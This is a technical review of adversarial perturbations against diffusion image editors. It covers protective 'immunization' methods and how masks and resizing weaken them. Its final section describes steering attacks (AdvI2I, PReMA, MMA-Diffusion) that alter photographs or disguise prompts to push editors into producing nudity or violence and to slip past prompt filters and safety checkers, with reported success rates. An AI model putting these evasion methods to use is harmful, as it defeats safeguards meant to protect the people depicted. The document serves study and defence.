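# Adversarial attacks on diffusion-based image editing, with and without masks

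## How diffusion editors use an image, a prompt and a mask

Diffusion-based image editors alter an existing picture using a diffusion model, a neural network that produces images by removing noise step by step. The user supplies a photograph and a short text prompt, such as a request to turn summer into winter, and gets back a new image that retains some of the old one. Some editors also take a mask, a black-and-white picture that marks where the change should go, and this is called mask-guided inpainting. Mask-free editors use only the photograph and prompt, and may change any pixel.

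An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that is meant to alter what a model does with the image. An attacker may perturb a photograph to get unsafe output from an editor with a harmless text prompt, while the photograph's owner may perturb it to make other people's edits fail. In both cases the perturbation has to reach the model with the photograph, so its effect depends on how the editor passes the photograph to the model. A mask removes part of the photograph, along with any perturbation there, before the model processes it.

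### Latent diffusion

Most diffusion editors work on a compressed form of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed this approach in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because the strongest pixel-based models took hundreds of GPU-days to train and used much of that computation on detail nobody can perceive. In their design, an autoencoder, trained once and then reused, compresses the images, and the diffusion model works only on the latents.

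The autoencoder's encoder, $\mathcal{E}$, turns an image $x$ into a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a grid several times smaller on each side. In Stable Diffusion, the open model built on this design, the grid is eight times smaller and each cell holds four numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card*. A 512 by 512 pixel colour photograph contains 786,432 numbers, and its latent contains 16,384. The decoder turns a latent back into pixels, with some loss.

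To train the diffusion model, one takes the latent of a training image, picks a random timestep $t$ between 1 and some maximum $T$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, more of it the larger $t$ is. The result is the noisy latent $z_t$. A second network, the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, receives $z_t$ and has to predict the noise. Its training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

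$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

The last input, $\tau_\theta(y)$, is the text condition. A text encoder $\tau_\theta$ converts the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors, and the denoiser's cross-attention layers blend those vectors into each location of the latent, with weights that depend on that location's current content. Generation starts from pure noise at timestep $T$. The denoiser predicts the noise, a sampling rule removes a little of it, and these steps repeat until timestep zero, when the decoder converts the latent into an image.

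The encoder does not reliably discard perturbations too faint to see, though discarding imperceptible detail is largely its purpose. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), which introduced the protection method PhotoGuard, demonstrated imperceptible perturbations that prevent realistic edits by large diffusion models. Such perturbations probably survive encoding because the encoder is trained to drop detail that matters little in ordinary photographs, and a perturbation computed against the encoder is not that kind of detail.

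### How the photograph gets in

A text-to-image model has no input for a photograph, so every editor has to add one. The simplest method, *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), leaves the model unchanged and starts denoising from a noisy copy of the user's picture instead of from pure noise. The noise covers fine detail but leaves the broad layout and colours, and the denoiser then fills in new detail consistent with them. The starting time $t_0$ controls how much noise is added. At $t_0 = 0$ the method returns the input, and at $t_0 = 1$ it returns a random image unrelated to the input. Meng and colleagues found values between 0.3 and 0.6 suitable for turning coloured brush strokes into realistic scenes. They also proved that the squared distance between input and output has an upper bound, which rises with the amount of noise.

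SDEdit can change any pixel in the image. The user chooses how much change to allow but not where, unless they use an optional extra channel to hold chosen parts fixed, which makes SDEdit a mask-guided method. The model receives the photograph only once, at the start, with noise already added, so a perturbation has to survive that noise to have any effect.

In *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022), denoising starts from pure noise, as in text-to-image generation, but at every step the denoiser also receives the clean latent of the photograph, stacked onto the noisy latent as extra channels. Stable Diffusion's latents have four channels, so InstructPix2Pix's first layer takes eight. Brooks and colleagues initialised the weights for the new channels to zero so that fine-tuning began from the original model's behaviour.

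SDEdit with a text-to-image model needs a description of the finished picture, whereas InstructPix2Pix takes an instruction, such as "make it afternoon" or "add a dragon". No large dataset paired photographs with such instructions and the edited results, so Brooks and colleagues generated one. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on 700 human-written examples, used it to produce 454,445 instructions with captions for the picture before and after each edit, and had Stable Diffusion render the pairs.

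Two dials set the balance between photograph and instruction. Write $c_I$ for the photograph, $c_T$ for the instruction and $\varnothing$ for an empty input. The sampler then replaces the plain noise prediction by

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\right] + s_T\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_T)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)\right]$$

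The first bracket is the difference the photograph makes to the prediction, and $s_I$ multiplies it. The second is the further difference the instruction makes, and $s_T$ multiplies that. A perturbation is part of the photograph, so it affects both brackets, and its influence can vary with $s_I$ and $s_T$. A result measured at one setting may therefore not hold at another.

InstructPix2Pix does not use a mask, so any pixel may change and the user cannot directly limit the edit to one region. How much a request to change the sky also alters a face depends on the wording of the request, the guidance settings and the training data.

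Inpainting models let the user choose which region to change. Stable Diffusion Inpainting adds five input channels to the first layer. Four hold the latent of the photograph with a region blanked out, and one holds the mask. The noisy latent takes up another four, for a total of nine. MMagic, an open-source toolkit for image generation, identifies this inpainter by checking for nine input channels. The model's developers trained it for 440,000 steps on images with synthetic masks, a quarter of which covered the whole picture.

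The user draws a mask to mark which pixels may change. The software blanks out that region before encoding the image, so anything the photograph contained there, including any perturbation, never reaches the encoder. The other pixels are supposed to stay the same, but they also pass through a lossy autoencoder, so they come back slightly different unless the surrounding software pastes the originals over the result.

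Newer editors use transformers, networks that process a sequence of small units called tokens. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), which describes an editor from Black Forest Labs, encodes the photograph into latent tokens and appends them to the tokens of the image being generated. Every token of the new image can then use information from every token of the photograph. Each token has an index showing which image it belongs to, 0 for the new image and 1 for the photograph, as if they were frames of a film. Stacking channels, as InstructPix2Pix does, did worse in Batifol and colleagues' first experiments. Appending tokens also lets the input and output differ in size.

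FLUX.1 Kontext also uses a variant of the training objective called flow matching. Its noisy latent is a linear mixture of image and noise, $z_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, where $x$ is the target image in latent form, and the network learns to predict the direction from image to noise, $\epsilon - x$. Generation still removes noise from a latent in steps, so the attacks and protections designed for diffusion editors also apply in principle.

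Qwen-Image, from Alibaba's Qwen team, encodes the photograph in two ways. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, processes the photograph and instruction together and passes its features to the text side of a 20-billion-parameter diffusion transformer. An autoencoder also encodes the photograph as a latent, which joins the noisy latent as additional tokens on the image side. The Qwen team found that the vision-language features help the model follow the instruction and that the latent keeps the result closer to the original.

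In Qwen-Image, the photograph helps form the text condition, so changing its pixels can alter the encoded instruction, which in older designs such as InstructPix2Pix is the same for every photograph. A perturbation computed against the autoencoder alone may leave the text condition intact, so the model still receives a usable description of the scene.

Neither FLUX.1 Kontext nor Qwen-Image requires a mask, but both are often used for local edits. Of the 1,026 test cases that Batifol and colleagues collected from users, 416 are requests to change one part of the picture. Without a mask, the prompt has to indicate which part to change, and it does so less exactly.

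### Editable region and kept region

Inpainting divides a photograph into an editable region, which the inpainter regenerates, and a kept region, which it is meant to preserve. These terms are less ambiguous than "masked" and "unmasked", because some papers use the mask to mark the editable region and others use it to mark the kept region.

On the model card for Stable Diffusion Inpainting, white marks the region to edit and black the region to keep. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which presents a protection method for inpainting, defines the mask $M$ in two opposite ways. Its background section introduces $M$ as the region to fill in. Its method section makes $M$ the region to keep and writes the model's input as $(x + \delta) \odot M$, where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In this formula $M$ is 1 in the kept region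 and 0 elsewhere, so the perturbation survives only in the kept region. Reading the formula with the first definition would wrongly place the perturbation in the region to fill in.

A person who misuses an inpainter on a portrait may keep the face, although one might expect them to repaint it. In the case that Choi and colleagues use to motivate their method, a malicious user leaves a celebrity's real face untouched and recognisable, and regenerates everything around it so that the celebrity appears to be under arrest.

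### Perturbations, budgets and access

The altered image is $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation. To keep the change hard to see, researchers set a perturbation budget $\eta$ and require $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta$. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Choi and colleagues use a budget of 16/255 in their main comparison. Digital images store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so no value may change by more than 16 steps, about 6 per cent of the range. The maximum norm does not limit how many pixels change, and usually nearly all of them do.

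The standard way of finding a perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits it to Madry and colleagues and calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its type. It repeats one update:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\eta\left(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{k}} J(x^{k})\right)\right)$$

Here $x^k$ is the altered image after $k$ rounds. The loss $J$ grows as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the maker of the perturbation wants. Its gradient $\nabla_{x^k} J$ gives the rate at which $J$ changes as each pixel value increases. The function $\mathrm{sign}$ reduces each rate to plus one, minus one or zero. The step size $\alpha$ is how far each value moves in a round. The projection $\Pi_\eta$ brings any value that differs from the original by more than $\eta$ back within that limit.

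A plus sign in the update increases the loss, and a minus sign decreases it. Papers can be careless about this sign; for example, Choi and colleagues aim to maximise their loss but print the update with a minus.

The methods differ almost entirely in $J$, which can depend on the latent alone, the denoiser's prediction, or the finished image. If $J$ depends only on the latent, the gradient has to pass back through the encoder only. If it depends on the finished image, the gradient has to pass back through many denoising steps, which takes much more computation.

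Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and having them is called white-box access. Someone with black-box access can only submit images and look at the results, so they usually rely on transfer, which means computing the perturbation on an available model and hoping it also works on the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) examined transfer between models of the same type and of different types, and also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Classifiers are much simpler than editors, so those results don't show whether transfer works on a system with two encoders and a transformer.

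*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, adds an intermediate level, gray-box access, in which the target model shares a public component with a model the attacker has. This is more common in image editing than one might expect. InstructPix2Pix builds on Stable Diffusion and its autoencoder. Qwen-Image processes photographs through two encoders, one of which comes from an earlier video model, Wan 2.1. The Qwen team froze that encoder and retrained only the decoder, so a perturbation computed against Wan's encoder also targets Qwen-Image's copy.

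### Who perturbs, and why

*AdvI2I* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat model of a steering attack, in which an altered photograph and a harmless prompt cause the editor to produce an unsafe image. Zhang and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which the person who perturbs the image needs protection from an adversary who uses the editor.

| | Steering attack | Protective perturbation |
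|---|---|---|
| Who makes the perturbation | A malicious user of the editor | The photograph's owner, or someone acting for the owner |
| What that person controls | The photograph and the prompt, at the time of the edit | The photograph, until publication |
| What the other side controls | The editor and any filters around it | The prompt, the mask, the choice of editor, and any processing beforehand |
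| What counts as success | Unsafe output from a harmless prompt | An edit that fails |

Typing an unsafe request is easier than altering an image, but a malicious user may still use the image because services inspect requests. Zeng and colleagues found that simple text filters catch most of the strangely worded prompts that earlier attacks relied on, whereas a harmless prompt contains nothing for such a filter to catch. A person who holds an editor's weights can run it at home without a filter and has little need of a perturbation. Steering attacks therefore matter mainly where a company runs the editor and controls access to the model, and users there often lack white-box access. White-box experiments show that an editor can be steered in this way, but they are not by themselves evidence that an outsider could steer a closed service.

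For protective perturbations, the *Raising the Cost* paper of 2023 set out the now standard story, and called the technique immunization: someone finds a photograph online and edits it with a text prompt, and the owner has perturbed it beforehand so that the edit goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues state the owner's task as two conditions on the published image $\tilde{x}$:

$$d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad F(g(\tilde{x})) \ne y$$

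The first requires $\tilde{x}$ to stay within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original, as measured by $d$, so that the photograph remains worth publishing. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, not the noise in a diffusion model. In the second, $F$ is the unwanted editor, $y$ is the result its user wants, and $g$ is anything the user does to the image first, from routine recompression to purification, which is processing meant to weaken or remove the perturbation.

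Protection is difficult because the owner must act first. The owner chooses one perturbation at publication and cannot change it in copies that others have already saved. The other party then picks $F$, $g$, the prompt and the mask, and can try again after a failure. This order also affects how to interpret experiments. White-box access is the natural setting for testing an attack because it is the worst case, but Zhang and colleagues observe that it is a lenient test of a protection, since owners can rarely inspect the service that will process their pictures.

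Masks make the owner's position harder still, because the user can draw endlessly many of them. Choi and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the owner and the malicious user consider the same part of the picture sensitive, typically a face or a body. The owner computes the perturbation with one mask around that part, and the user later draws another. Masks used to compute the perturbation are called seen masks, and those that appear only afterwards are called unseen masks. The assumption is reasonable for portraits but harder to apply to a street scene with a dozen people, where it is less clear which part both would choose.

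### The editors of late 2026

People have moved on from most of the systems described above. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (October 2026) compares Qwen-Image-2.0 and 2.1, Seedream 4.5 and 5.0, Wan2.7-Image-Pro, HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct, Step Image Edit 2, FireRed-Image-Edit-1.1 and the older GPT-Image-1. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs, lists OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Nano Banana and xAI's Grok Imagine as the most advanced closed editors.

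The original Qwen-Image, whose inputs are documented, does not need a mask. The closed services disclose much less about how they work, and *MIRAGE* treats them as systems that take a picture and an editing prompt. They may not all be diffusion editors. Batifol and colleagues distinguish their own model from editors built into large multimodal systems that generate images autoregressively (piece by piece in sequence), and they list GPT-Image and Google's image generator among the systems embedded in multimodal language models.

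People who want to specify exactly where an edit goes can still use mask-guided inpainting. Black Forest Labs offers a dedicated inpainter, FLUX.1 Fill, as well as Kontext. Stable Diffusion Inpainting is still available from a mirror, although its original page is gone.

The newer open models still use an image encoder, the component through which perturbations have traditionally worked. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) state in a footnote to *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* that Qwen-Image-2.0 contains an intermediate version of the autoencoder they describe. This autoencoder differs from the one in the first Qwen-Image, so a perturbation made for the old one would have to transfer to the new one.

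## Which part of a perturbation reaches the editor

An editor rarely works on the exact file its user uploads. The software first resizes or crops the photograph and rescales its pixel values, and an inpainter then blanks the editable region. The encoder then turns the picture into a latent for the denoiser. A mask-free editor therefore receives the perturbation over the whole picture, at whatever strength remains after resizing, while an inpainter receives only the part on the kept region. After denoising, many inpainting tools paste the original kept pixels over the result.

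### Resizing and cropping

*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that editors shrink photographs before encoding them. People typically share photographs of 10 to 30 megapixels, which editors reduce to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. The owner of a photograph doesn't know how much a future editor will shrink it.

Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so if a perturbation raises one pixel and lowers the next, the two changes mostly cancel. Perturbations from projected gradient descent are weakened badly because the method takes the sign of each pixel's gradient separately, which makes the result look much like random static. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, shrinking the width and height by a factor $s$ reduces the energy (mean squared change per pixel) of such a perturbation to $1/s^2$ of its original value. At a quarter of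 the original width, the typical change per pixel is about a quarter of what it was. Much of what survives shrinking is still fine-grained, but FLUX.2-klein, a Black Forest Labs model, responded most to broad, smooth patterns. It was the only editor they tested with patterns of different fineness.

How much of a perturbation is lost in downscaling depends on its pattern as well as its budget. If the perturbation consists of uniform square blocks, and each block shrinks to exactly one pixel, averaging removes nothing. An image owner who knew the downscaling factor could build the perturbation that way.

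To measure the loss from shrinking, Guo and colleagues edited each photograph with and without its perturbation, using the same instruction and random seed. They compared the two edits with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed by a neural network. Zero means the edits are identical, and higher values mean the perturbation changed the edit more. For perturbations computed at full size on two-megapixel photographs, the distance was 0.157 without shrinking, 0.077 at half the width and 0.044 at a third.

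Their main experiment used 160 photographs with a median size of 11.3 megapixels and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They shrank the photographs by factors of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and edited them with four mask-free editors: InstructPix2Pix and three versions of FLUX.2, the successor to Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1. They computed some perturbations on a one-megapixel copy of the photograph, then enlarged them to fit the original. They computed others with expectation over transformation, the standard remedy for unpredictable processing, by shrinking the photograph by a different random factor in each round. The distances below are for the smallest FLUX.2 editor. Mist is an earlier protection, and SRIM is Guo and colleagues' own.

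| Perturbation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, one-megapixel copy | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.097 |
| Mist, random factors | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.274 | 0.192 |
| SRIM's loss, one-megapixel copy | 0.211 | 0.185 | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| SRIM's loss, random factors | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.466 |

The one-megapixel perturbations lose more than half their effect between a factor of 2 and a factor of 8. Random factors help a great deal but still leave a drop at 8, because maximising an average favours the middle of the range. SRIM aims at the weakest factor instead:

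$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \min_{s}\ \frac{\|\mathcal{E}(R_s(x+\delta)) - \mathcal{E}(R_s x)\|_2}{\|\mathcal{E}(R_s x)\|_2}$$

Here $R_s$ shrinks the picture by $s$, and the fraction is the relative change in the latent. The photograph's size determines the range of factors to cover, which is 1.7 to 7.1 for 12 megapixels. SRIM spaces a few factors (six for 12 megapixels) evenly in ratio across that range. Each round uses one of them, most often one at which the latent has moved least. Guo and colleagues also show, in a simplified linear model, that the best achievable protection at the weakest factor declines only with the logarithm of the range's width.

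Spacing the factors seems to matter more than focusing on the weak ones. In a smaller test on 40 photographs, choosing almost evenly among the spaced factors gave a worst case of 0.406, slightly better than the 0.398 from SRIM's default. Random factors gave 0.360. Guo and colleagues also attribute most of the gain to the spacing.

A pattern that survives the resize is also visible to people. At one megapixel, the LPIPS distance between protected and original photographs was 0.207 for SRIM and 0.153 for Mist with random factors. When Guo and colleagues matched SRIM and the best earlier method for visibility, SRIM still disrupted edits about twice as much. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut SRIM's worst-case score from 0.398 to 0.150. They did not test inpainters, so it is unknown how these losses combine with those from a mask.

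Cropping discards the perturbation outside the crop and leaves the rest unchanged, unless the software then enlarges the crop and blends neighbouring pixels again. When Choi and colleagues cropped protected photographs and enlarged them to their original size, their method's lead over PhotoGuard roughly halved on one of their measures.

Rescaling the pixel values barely weakens the perturbation. Software commonly maps the stored range of 0 to 255 onto a range from −1 to 1, which scales the photograph and the perturbation by the same factor. A budget of 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 32/255, the same share of the new range. Saving the file has already rounded every pixel value to a whole number, but that matters little when the budget is several units on the 0 to 255 scale.

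### Masking

Up to this point, the two kinds of editor process the photograph in the same way. The inpainter then blanks the editable region, so the encoder receives only $(x+\delta)\odot M$, where $M$ is 1 on the kept region and 0 elsewhere.

Take a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels that needs no resizing, with a budget of 16/255. It contains 786,432 colour values. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, measures the total size of the perturbation, and is largest when every value moves by the full 16 steps:

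$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \frac{16}{255}\sqrt{786{,}432} \approx 55.6$$

A mask-free editor can receive all of this. Now suppose that someone uses an inpainter to keep only a face, which covers 10 per cent of the pixels, and regenerates the rest. About 78,643 perturbed values remain:

$$\|\delta \odot M\|_2 \le \frac{16}{255}\sqrt{78{,}643} \approx 17.6$$

The limit on each value is unchanged, but only a tenth of the values remain. The norm falls by only about two thirds because it grows with the square root of the number of values. About 410 of the 4,096 cells in the 64 by 64 latent lie over the face.

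Real perturbations are smaller than these maxima. Choi and colleagues measured norms of 20.8 to 23.3 for three methods that perturb the whole picture at this budget, which corresponds to a typical change of six or seven steps per value. The norms were 7.6 and 7.9 for two methods that perturb only the sensitive region, usually a face. The ratio between the two groups is close to the one in the example. It would fit regions covering 11 to 14 per cent of the picture if the typical change per value were the same in both groups.

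The tenth of the perturbation that falls on the face may also have little effect alone, because the perturbation was computed for its combined effect over the whole picture. An owner who expects inpainting can compute a perturbation for the face only, but then has to guess where the user will draw the edge of the mask.

*Structure Disruption* (2025), which presents a protection against inpainters, claims that whole-image protections cannot work well against them because the model ignores the unmasked area. This wording is confusing because the paper uses "masked" for the region that may change, and the unmasked area is the part of the image that an inpainter receives. The claim may also be too strong. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) shows a protection not designed for inpainting disrupting both a Stable Diffusion 2.0 inpainter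 and a transformer-based FLUX inpainter. In the examples, the inpainters either drew a new object as though the original were missing or produced unrealistic pictures. These are selected examples without measurements, so they show that such a perturbation can disrupt an inpainter but not how often it does.

How much of a perturbation remains depends on what the user wants to change. Someone who removes a bystander or a watermark keeps nearly the whole picture. If 10 per cent of the picture is editable instead of 90, the largest norm in the example is about 52.8, only slightly less than for a mask-free editor.

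Khachaturov, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Markpainting*, studied edits of this kind before diffusion models became the usual tool for inpainting. They perturbed photographs so that an inpainter would fill the blank patch with a picture they had chosen. If that picture was the original photograph with its watermark, an inpainter used to remove the watermark would paint it back in. The perturbation lay entirely outside the patch, because the inpainter never receives the patch's original pixels and so they have no gradient. It could still control what filled the patch because inpainters use the whole scene. For example, to fill a hole where a squirrel's eye belongs, an inpainter needs the animal's shape and pose, because the nearby fur suggests only more fur.

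Khachaturov and colleagues tested six inpainters on 16 photographs. At a budget of 0.05, slightly below 16/255, the distance between the filled patch and the chosen picture fell by 17 per cent for the weakest inpainter and by 49 per cent for EdgeConnect, a more advanced one. An inpainter that makes more use of the surroundings gives a perturbation there more influence, which may explain why the better inpainter was easier to manipulate.

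Since an owner rarely knows which patch someone will remove, they also made a version for unknown masks. It applies expectation over transformation to masks instead of sizes. Each round picks one rectangle from a random set and improves the perturbation for that mask. They tested it with other random masks covering 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent of the picture. The effect varied widely between inpainters and between photographs, and they left the reasons to later work. The test masks left at least nine tenths of the perturbation in place, so the results are little evidence of how well it works when a user keeps only a face.

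### Encoding

In a mask-free editor, every latent cell comes from perturbed pixels. In the inpainting example, about 3,686 cells lie over the blanked area, and their content hardly depends on what the photograph showed there. Each cell also depends on pixels outside its own 8 by 8 block, so cells just outside the face pick up some of the perturbation, and cells just inside its edge mix perturbed pixels with blank ones.

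The perturbation can still damage the whole picture, since the denoiser has to make the new background fit the face. The denoiser's layers carry information from the kept cells to all the others, and with it the effect of the perturbation. Choi and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they perturbed a face and had the inpainter regenerate only the eyes. The new eyes came out deformed even though the perturbation on the eyes never entered the model, probably because of the perturbation that remained on the rest of the face.

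### The first denoising step

Ordinary diffusion models form outlines and large shapes first and add fine detail late. Choi and colleagues noticed that in inpainters, however, facial features appear in the kept region after the first denoising step. They think this is likely because an inpainter receives the kept region as an extra input and is trained to reconstruct the complete picture, so it learns to copy and paste that region. They didn't run an experiment to isolate this cause.

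The training loss gives some independent support for their explanation. A denoiser trained on squared error does best when its prediction corresponds to the average of all images that fit its inputs:

$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z_t, c]$$

Here $c$ stands for everything the denoiser receives besides the noisy latent $z_t$. At the start, $z_t$ is noise, so only the prompt guides a text-to-image model. Many pictures fit the prompt, and their average is a blur. For an inpainter, all the pictures that fit have the same kept region, so their average is sharp there and blurred elsewhere.

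A perturbation on the kept region can therefore affect the picture from the first step, and DiffusionGuard, Choi and colleagues' protection, targets only that step. But an early effect may not last. In *SPIN*, which concerns editors that follow instructions, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that later denoising may weaken the effect of perturbations aimed at an intermediate stage. An inpainter receives the perturbed latent again at every step, which gives the perturbation more chances to act than in SDEdit, where the photograph enters once.

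Newer editors may also show fine detail this early, but this is less certain. The averaging argument doesn't depend on the type of network, and it also covers flow matching, which uses a squared-error loss too. A transformer that receives the clean kept region should therefore also copy it early. The argument is harder to apply to mask-free editors because no pixel is certain to stay the same. If the instruction is to change the sky, a face in the foreground may be sharp from the start, but if the instruction is to turn the photograph into a watercolour, probably nothing will be. The argument is also weaker for editors that finish in very few steps, such as the smaller FLUX.2 models (four steps in Guo and colleagues' tests), because developers often train such models further with a different loss.

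Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, provide some evidence that the input photograph's influence also comes early in FLUX.1 Kontext, a transformer that edits without a mask. They gave the editor a photograph, used the same photograph as the desired result, and measured at each timestep how sensitive the prediction error was to small changes in the photograph's tokens and in those of the image being generated. The error was more sensitive to the photograph's tokens during the early, noisy steps and to the generated image's tokens later.

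This sensitivity is weaker evidence than what Choi and colleagues observed, because it doesn't show whether the editor is taking fine detail from the photograph or only its layout. Some early reliance on the photograph is also bound to occur, because the generated image is still almost pure noise. The test favoured copying too, since the desired result was the photograph itself. Choi and colleagues tested their protection only on Stable Diffusion inpainters and InstructPix2Pix, so early detail in a transformer inpainter is a reasonable expectation that hasn't been tested directly.

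### Pasting the kept pixels back

A mask-free editor returns the decoder's output as is, so any part of the photograph may change. This can spoil a forgery even without a perturbation. When Choi and colleagues asked InstructPix2Pix to show celebrities in jail, four of the people in their examples came out looking like someone else.

With an inpainter, the software can copy the kept pixels from the uploaded photograph over the output. Choi and colleagues did this before all their measurements, following earlier work. In their protected examples, the kept face came out noisy and blurred without this step. Copying restores the face exactly as the owner published it, including the perturbation, so only the regenerated surroundings show any damage. They also noticed a seam between face and background in protected pictures, which they attributed to the inpainter getting the colours wrong.

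Pasting also makes a score averaged over the whole picture understate the damage. In the pasted region, the edits of a protected and an unprotected photograph can differ only by the perturbation, however badly the inpainter failed. The understatement is slight if the user kept only a face and large if the user changed only a small patch, so such scores are hard to compare between masks of different sizes.

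## Altered images that steer an editor towards unsafe output

Researchers have tested steering attacks, which pair an altered photograph with a harmless prompt, on both Stable Diffusion inpainters and mask-free editors. The strongest attacks succeed in roughly 60 to 85 per cent of attempts when no safeguard is active. It is unclear whether a mask makes an editor easier or harder to steer, because some attacks work better on an inpainter and others on a mask-free editor. The two main studies also did not measure how often the same editors produce unsafe pictures from unaltered photographs.

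### Pixels in place of an unsafe prompt

An editor that learned to draw nudity in training will usually draw it when a prompt asks for it. AdvI2I, an attack by Zeng and colleagues, alters the photograph so that a harmless prompt leads the denoiser to nearly the same latent that an unsafe prompt would have produced from the original. This is possible because the denoiser combines the photograph with the prompt, so a change to the photograph can imitate a change to the text. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate network, the generator, to make the alterations, and it can also alter photographs that were not in its training data.

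*Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (Wang, Ge and Wang, 2025) introduced PReMA, which targets a particular unsafe picture that the attacker chooses, whereas AdvI2I targets a general concept, such as nudity or violence. PReMA alters the photograph until the editor's output resembles the target picture, whatever the fixed, harmless prompt asks for. With an inpainter, only the editable region has to match.

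AdvI2I controlled an editor's output through the image alone before PReMA, which Wang and colleagues call the first attack to do so. Khachaturov and colleagues also made inpainters produce a chosen picture in 2021, though their work concerned watermarks rather than unsafe content.

Wang and colleagues use a toy editor with a single cross-attention layer to argue that such attacks should be possible in general. They fix the prompt and the desired output, then solve for an input latent that connects them. This requires inverting matrices that may not be invertible. Even if the latent exists, the argument doesn't show that any photograph close to the original would encode to it, so the case for the attack rests on experiments.

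*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier attack that both papers build on, puts the unsafe content in the prompt. It disguises an unsafe request so that a filter finds no forbidden word in it, while the text encoder still gives it nearly the original meaning. The attack also alters the photograph, but to get the finished picture past the safety checker. Its best-known results, 83 per cent success on Midjourney and 90 per cent on Leonardo.Ai, are for services that screen prompts, where the attack relies on the disguised text, so they are not evidence that altered pixels can steer an editor.

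### Success with and without a mask

Zeng and colleagues tested AdvI2I on InstructPix2Pix, which needs no mask, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting. They compared it with three other attacks. The first, direct optimisation, computes a perturbation without the trained generator. The second, an encoder-only attack, does not use the denoiser and makes the photograph's latent decode to something like a target picture. The third is a version of MMA-Diffusion adapted to keep the disguised unsafe prompts.

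The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with no safeguards in place. Zeng and colleagues used NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, to identify nudity, and Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images, to identify violence.

| Attack | InstructPix2Pix, nudity | Inpainting, nudity | InstructPix2Pix, violence | Inpainting, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvI2I | 81.5 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
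| Direct optimisation | 18.5 | 55.0 | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Encoder-only | 19.0 | 41.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Adapted MMA-Diffusion | 68.5 | 42.0 | 71.5 | 47.5 |

The full AdvI2I method steers the two editors equally easily. The one-point gap between them is well within chance for a test of 200 pairs of photograph and prompt. The other gaps for nudity, between 22 and 37 points, are far too large to be chance. Direct optimisation and the encoder-only attack did much better on the inpainter, but adapted MMA-Diffusion did much better on InstructPix2Pix. The violence results, which used a different detector, follow the same pattern, so it probably isn't a quirk of NudeNet.

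The inpainter resists no better than InstructPix2Pix, even though the mask removes part of the perturbation, probably because the mask can also remove content that would discourage an unsafe edit. In Zeng and colleagues' nudity examples, the editable region covers the clothing, so the inpainter never receives the clothes and fills the region based partly on the surrounding skin. InstructPix2Pix still receives the clothes, and its training favours keeping whatever the instruction doesn't mention. A weak perturbation might therefore be enough to steer the inpainter but not InstructPix2Pix, while a strong one works on both. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

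The reversed result for adapted MMA-Diffusion is harder to explain. InstructPix2Pix may follow the attack's unsafe prompts more readily than the inpainter does. Since the inpainter follows plainly worded unsafe requests very well, its difficulty may be with the disguised wording. Zeng and colleagues attribute MMA-Diffusion's lower success to its limited use of the image, but that does not explain the 26-point difference between editors.

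AdvI2I's headline rates also somewhat overstate how well the attack works on new photographs. Zeng and colleagues combined 200 photographs with ten prompts to make 2,000 pairs, then used 1,800 for training and 200 for testing, so nearly every test photograph must have appeared in training with another prompt. When they tried photographs that were new to the generator, success for nudity fell to 68.5 per cent on InstructPix2Pix and 76.0 per cent on the inpainter. For violence it fell to 66.5 and 74.5 per cent. The attack succeeded slightly more often on the inpainter in these tests, but the difference could be due to chance.

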